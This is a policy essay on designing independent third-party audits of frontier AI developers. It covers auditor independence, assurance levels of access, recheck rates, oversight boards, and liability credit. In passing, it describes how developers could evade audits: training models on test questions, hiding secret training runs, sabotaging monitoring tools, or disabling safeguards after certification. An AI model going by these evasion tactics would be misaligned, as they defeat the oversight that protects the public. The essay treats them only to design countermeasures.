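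*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds large gaps in AEF-1, the Forum's more detailed standard. AEF-1 covers evaluators' current employment by the developer but not recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. Bak-Coleman imagines a man who co-founds an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluation organization. While he evaluates his old company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. He also worries that the company won't invite him back if he criticizes it, and no rule about payment removes that worry.

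A waiting period before people can move between developers and auditors would close some of these gaps, but it would exclude many of the people who know the most about frontier models. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting people who recently worked for a developer do narrow technical work on an audit but not lead it.

The small number of developers is a harder problem. In other fields, auditors often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. An auditor whose clients all pay the same needs at least seven of them to stay below 15%, but only six companies signed the White House agreement. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* similarly argues that the many small organizations that assess AI can easily become dependent on the companies they assess.

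### How much the auditor can see

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much an auditor can conclude from a given amount of time and access.

| Level | Time and access | Rough cost | What the auditor could find | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks; prompts to several versions of one system, a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that only skilled testers can bring out; any deliberate concealment |
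| AAL-2, moderate | Months; a partial view inside key systems, safety records, interviews | $1m or more | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; full access and authority to examine anything | Several million a year | Most concealment; major secret training runs | Sabotaged monitoring tools; collusion among several parties |
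| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Several million a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

Stating the audit's level makes it harder for a company to exaggerate what a pass means. After an AAL-1 audit, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. After an AAL-2 audit, the auditor might add that they had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that the company followed its rules for releasing the system. Neither statement would justify advertising that experts had found the product safe.

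Deeper access also helps auditors avoid what Brundage and colleagues call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the thing they examined but wrong about the company. A company might show auditors its safest product while using a more dangerous model internally. It might protect its public chatbot well but store the underlying model where a thief could copy it. Or it might combine individually safe parts into an unsafe system.

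A company can also change the product after the audit. Suppose an auditor tests the medical chatbot with a filter that blocks dangerous doses, and the developer later switches the filter off for a hospital that finds it annoying. The report still accurately describes the version tested, but the hospital no longer uses that version. Brundage and colleagues propose that certificates lapse automatically after important changes. At AAL-2 and above, auditors would also check that the model they tested is the one the public gets.

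METR's November review of Anthropic is the best evidence in the AI field that access matters. It showed how close the company's private estimate of its research speedup was to a factor of 2. METR's resident team now has much more access than AAL-1 calls for, but less than AAL-3, because Anthropic still controls what the team can see. The team also uses Anthropic's offices and equipment, although Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it operationally.

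Developers reasonably fear that auditors will leak trade secrets. The National Institute of Standards and Technology avoids this in its face-recognition tests by letting companies run their models through a special interface instead of handing them over. This approach suits tests of a model better than investigations of a company, which require documents and interviews. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst, as financial auditors sometimes do.

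### Whether the criteria measure results or paperwork

Audits are hardest to reduce to box-ticking when they check results that outsiders can measure again. A careless developer can quickly copy a good safety policy, but faking such results is harder. The strongest evidence for auditing results is the Meta housing settlement, which outside researchers could test with cheap ads.

But companies tend to improve the number and neglect whatever it leaves out. Developers may also train a model on the test. To prevent this, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep their questions private and developers to promise not to store or train on them. Auditors could also plant distinctive text in a test and check later whether a new model recognizes it.

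Vague criteria can make audits inconsistent. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which food inspectors who looked at the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomized trial, training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent. Rules can also be too detailed. Accounting research suggests that auditors with a long checklist may stop using their judgment, which they need most in unusual cases. A sensible compromise is to specify the outcome that matters and let auditors choose how to test for it.

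Standards bodies have mostly tried to improve audits of paperwork by improving the certifiers. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for organizations that certify companies' AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds rules about AI expertise to the general rules for certifiers, which already require impartiality and bar certifiers from consulting on management systems. This should make it harder for firms without AI expertise to sell certificates, but certification still doesn't require anyone to test a product. Management-system certification for workplace safety has been associated with fewer injuries, but nobody has shown a similar link for AI.

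Few existing audit methods examine both procedures and results, according to Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. They built a prototype that does, tried it on a public agency's tool for allocating resources, and asked experts to review it. We can learn from early tests like these whether auditors find a method usable, but not whether it prevents harm.

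Auditors may also accurately measure the wrong thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) lists eight conditions that third-party assessment must meet to be effective. It stresses that testers still struggle to build evaluations that measure what they intend, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. The nonprofit worries, among other things, that assessments will overlook the most important causes of risk or the harms that affect people most. No independence rule would help if an expert, well-funded auditor measured the medical chatbot's politeness instead of its risks to patients.

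Complaints from the public could help auditors choose what to measure. Raji and colleagues suggest a national system for reporting AI incidents and point out that complaints about nursing homes have predicted their later inspection results. But people in poor and minority neighborhoods are less likely to complain about some problems, such as bad streets, so a regulator would have to look for harm in places that report little of it.

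### What outsiders can read

Publishing audit reports lets other experts notice weak audits and lets customers avoid bad products, but the evidence that publication changes conduct is mixed. Raji and colleagues cite one study in which food businesses complied better once inspectors' findings became public, and others in which disclosure did little. Some restaurant inspectors gave inflated grades. New York City's bias-audit law shows that companies may also avoid an audit so they don't have to publish it.

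As a compromise, American accounting regulators keep their criticism of an audit firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes the problem within 12 months. A similar rule could encourage AI developers to cooperate, but 12 months is too long for a product that may be obsolete by then. Even a month seems too long if a chatbot is recommending adult doses of medicine for children.

Companies can also publish a report but redact the important parts. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The public would get a summary with the auditor's statement that it is fair, and an arbitrator could settle disputes over redactions. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an online essay about New York's frontier AI law, argues that confidentiality agreements should not keep findings from regulators.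 That seems right, and Illinois's SB 315 is weaker because it gives officials only the redacted report.

Raji and colleagues also propose registering every audit in a database, even if the public could read only summaries. With such a database, New York researchers could have counted the city's bias audits in minutes instead of spending 18 months looking for them.

### How many audits to recheck

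Back-checks deter an auditor from passing a bad system if the auditor expects to lose more from a false pass than to gain from it:

recheck rate × detection rate × loss if caught > gain

Suppose an auditor gains $200,000 from a false pass, perhaps because the client will renew its contract. If a recheck exposes a false pass 80% of the time and the auditor then loses $5 million in fines and future business, the regulator has to recheck more than 5% of audits to make false passes unprofitable. At 5%, the auditor's expected loss (0.05 × 0.8 × $5 million) equals the $200,000 gain.

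The rate rises quickly if rechecks are less reliable or the auditor has less to lose:

| Chance that a recheck exposes a false pass | Rechecks needed if the loss is $5m | Rechecks needed if the loss is $1m |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | More than 5% | More than 25% |
| 40% | More than 10% | More than 50% |
| 10% | More than 40% | Impossible |
| 5% | More than 80% | Impossible |

"Impossible" means that even rechecking every audit would not make honesty more profitable than dishonesty. A small nonprofit with $1 million can't pay a $5 million fine, so large fines won't deter it unless it carries insurance or values its reputation.

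Dishonest audits are harder to detect for frontier models because there is no agreed measure of the models' risks, so even honest auditors may disagree. Suppose rechecks contradict honest auditors 30% of the time and dishonest ones 50% of the time. Cheating then raises the chance that a recheck contradicts an auditor by only 20 percentage points, and the regulator has to recheck more than 20% of audits to deter cheating.

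Worse, this policy punishes honest auditors. At a 20% recheck rate, an honest auditor can expect to lose 0.2 × 0.3 × $5 million, or $300,000, on every audit. Few firms would accept the work, because that is the entire price of a cheap AAL-1 audit.

A regulator should therefore reserve large penalties for failures that can be checked against facts, such as an auditor reporting tests it never ran, and treat differences of judgment as a reason to investigate. Brundage and colleagues suggest two practices that would make honest disagreement easier to recognize. Auditors could write down their tests and pass marks before seeing any results. Researchers could also give several auditors the same evidence and measure how often they agree, which would replace my invented 30% with a measured figure.

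Rechecks also need to be unannounced. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients reported cleaner hospitals around the time of inspections. A developer that knows when the second auditor is coming could likewise tighten its safeguards temporarily.

### Who checks the auditors

Someone has to run the rechecks and punish auditors who cheat. Raji and colleagues propose an audit oversight board, either within a public agency or separate from it. The board could make developers change auditors regularly, ban auditors from selling other services to their clients, and discipline those who break the rules. It could also vet auditors and give them access that matches the scope of each audit. Journalists, law firms and public-interest groups could qualify as well as academics, and an auditor that sold a company's secrets could lose its credentials.

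They prefer accreditation by a professional body to government licenses, because research on other occupations suggests that licensing reduces the supply of workers without clearly improving quality. But a professional body may protect its members. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with many board members from outside the AI and auditing industries. A government would approve its standards, and several governments might appoint and remove its board members so that none could control it.

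The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearinghouse that would both accredit and fund auditors. Auditors would then have a single funder with no product to sell, but that funder would also have great power over them, because an auditor who disagreed with its methods might have no other source of accreditation or funding.

California may provide an early test of public checks on AI developers' claims. Its 2025 law on frontier developers, SB 53, lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence about those practices, and government bodies can then verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), by a Carnegie Endowment team led by Scott Singer, recommends that the state strengthen its system for evaluating AI and make sure officials hear enough about serious incidents. It also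 recommends preparing for AI that fully automates AI research, which could change models faster than yearly audits can follow.

The Carnegie team sees SB 53 partly as a way to gather evidence for better laws later. This is reasonable while experts disagree about the risks, but it depends on companies making claims that someone can check. A promise to "monitor models appropriately" gives a verifier almost nothing to check. California still has to decide how detailed companies' safety frameworks should be, and that decision may matter as much as who verifies them.

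### What happens after a bad finding

An honest report changes little if the company can ignore it. In Gujarat, plants cut their pollution mainly when they would otherwise have faced a serious penalty. Bogen notes that when assessors work from a defined standard, a failed assessment can trigger repairs or keep a product off the market.

However, severe consequences, such as delaying a valuable release, give the developer more reason to pressure the auditor. If the auditor's gain from a false pass rises from $200,000 to $2 million, the recheck rate needed to deter it rises from 5% to 50%. It therefore helps if the auditor only reports the facts and a regulator decides what to do about them. The auditor may still feel pressure, but it can truthfully say that it didn't block the release.

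Companies can also respond to a finding with a plan they never carry out, so the auditor should test the product again after the deadline. Developers need a chance to correct factual errors before publication. Brundage and colleagues would record a company's objections alongside the auditor's answers, so that readers could distinguish factual corrections from complaints.

Making auditors liable for bad audits gives them another reason to look carefully. The best-known evidence is the PIP breast-implant case, but one case can't show whether liability generally makes auditors more careful. Auditors may respond by capping their liability in contracts, asking narrower questions or refusing to examine the riskiest systems, which most need auditing. Brundage and colleagues favor limited protection for auditors who follow best practice, as long as it doesn't leave victims with nobody to sue.

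Losing accreditation can be a useful penalty because it doesn't depend on the auditor's wealth. The US Food and Drug Administration may withdraw an auditor's accreditation if the auditor certifies a food supplier that later causes a disease outbreak. A similar rule for AI should exempt auditors who reported the fault, or auditors will avoid risky clients.

### Legal credit that a developer can lose

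Lawmakers who give developers legal credit for passing an audit can make that credit partial and revoke it if a developer hid facts from the auditor. In the earlier example of the $4 million precaution and the $1 million audit, suppose 90% of careless developers pass, but only by hiding something, and victims' lawyers uncover the concealment in 40% of cases.

| Legal effect of passing | Developer's cost with care | Developer's cost with neglect |
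|---|---|---|
| No audit | $6.50m | $10.00m |
| Full immunity | $5.13m | $2.00m |
| Full immunity, lost if the developer hid facts | $5.13m | $5.60m |
| Half of liability removed | $6.31m | $6.50m |
| Half removed, lost if the developer hid facts | $6.31m | $8.30m |

Full immunity makes neglect cheaper than care, but care becomes cheaper if developers that hid facts lose their immunity. With half credit, care is already cheaper by about $0.2 million, and adding the same rule increases the difference to about $2 million.

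The table probably overstates how well immunity works when a developer can lose it. Care is cheaper for the developer under that rule only if lawyers uncover concealment more than about 35% of the time. But immunity often ends a lawsuit before the victim can demand documents, so the lawyers may never be able to look for it. Partial credit lets the lawsuit continue, which gives victims some compensation and makes someone more likely to discover what the auditor didn't see.

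Credit should also expire when the product changes substantially. If a certificate lasts three years and the developer replaces the chatbot after six months, the credit covers an unaudited product for two and a half years. Developers could avoid this rule by calling every new model a minor update, and there is no agreed standard yet for how large a change should require a new audit. A law could start with changes that are easy to identify, such as a newly trained model or the removal of a safeguard.

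Brundage and colleagues neither endorse nor reject liability shields for developers. They think the case for a shield is strongest when users knowingly misuse a model in ways that best practice could not have prevented. They write that a broad shield in return for a shallow audit "would make things worse from almost all stakeholders' perspectives".

### Tested designs and untested ones

Most of these designs are still proposals, at least for AI. The evidence for each varies greatly:

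| Design | Best evidence so far | Use in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors, pooled pay and back-checks together | Randomized trial in Gujarat | Proposed |
| Inspection of auditors | Comparison of foreign financial auditors that US inspectors could and could not visit | State officials reviewed New York City's checks of 32 companies |
| Numerical targets for results | Outside tests of Meta's housing ads | Used under a court order |
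| Public reports | Mixed results in food safety | New York City; few employers published |
| Deep access | METR's reviews of Anthropic | Early trials; AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible in January 2026 |
| Standards for certifiers | No known study of ISO/IEC 42006's effects | In use |
| Required response to findings | Pollution fell where Gujarat's regulator punished severely | EU platforms must adopt a plan or explain their refusal |
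| Liability for auditors | Court rulings on PIP implants | Untested |
| Partial credit that a developer can lose | Pollution credit for companies that disclose and repair | Proposed for audits |

There are too few frontier developers for a trial like Gujarat's, but many companies use hiring software. New York City could randomly divide the employers that need a bias audit into two groups. One group would keep choosing its own auditors. The city would assign auditors to the other group, pay them from a common fund and have a second auditor recalculate a fifth of the results. The city would first have to find out which employers need an audit.
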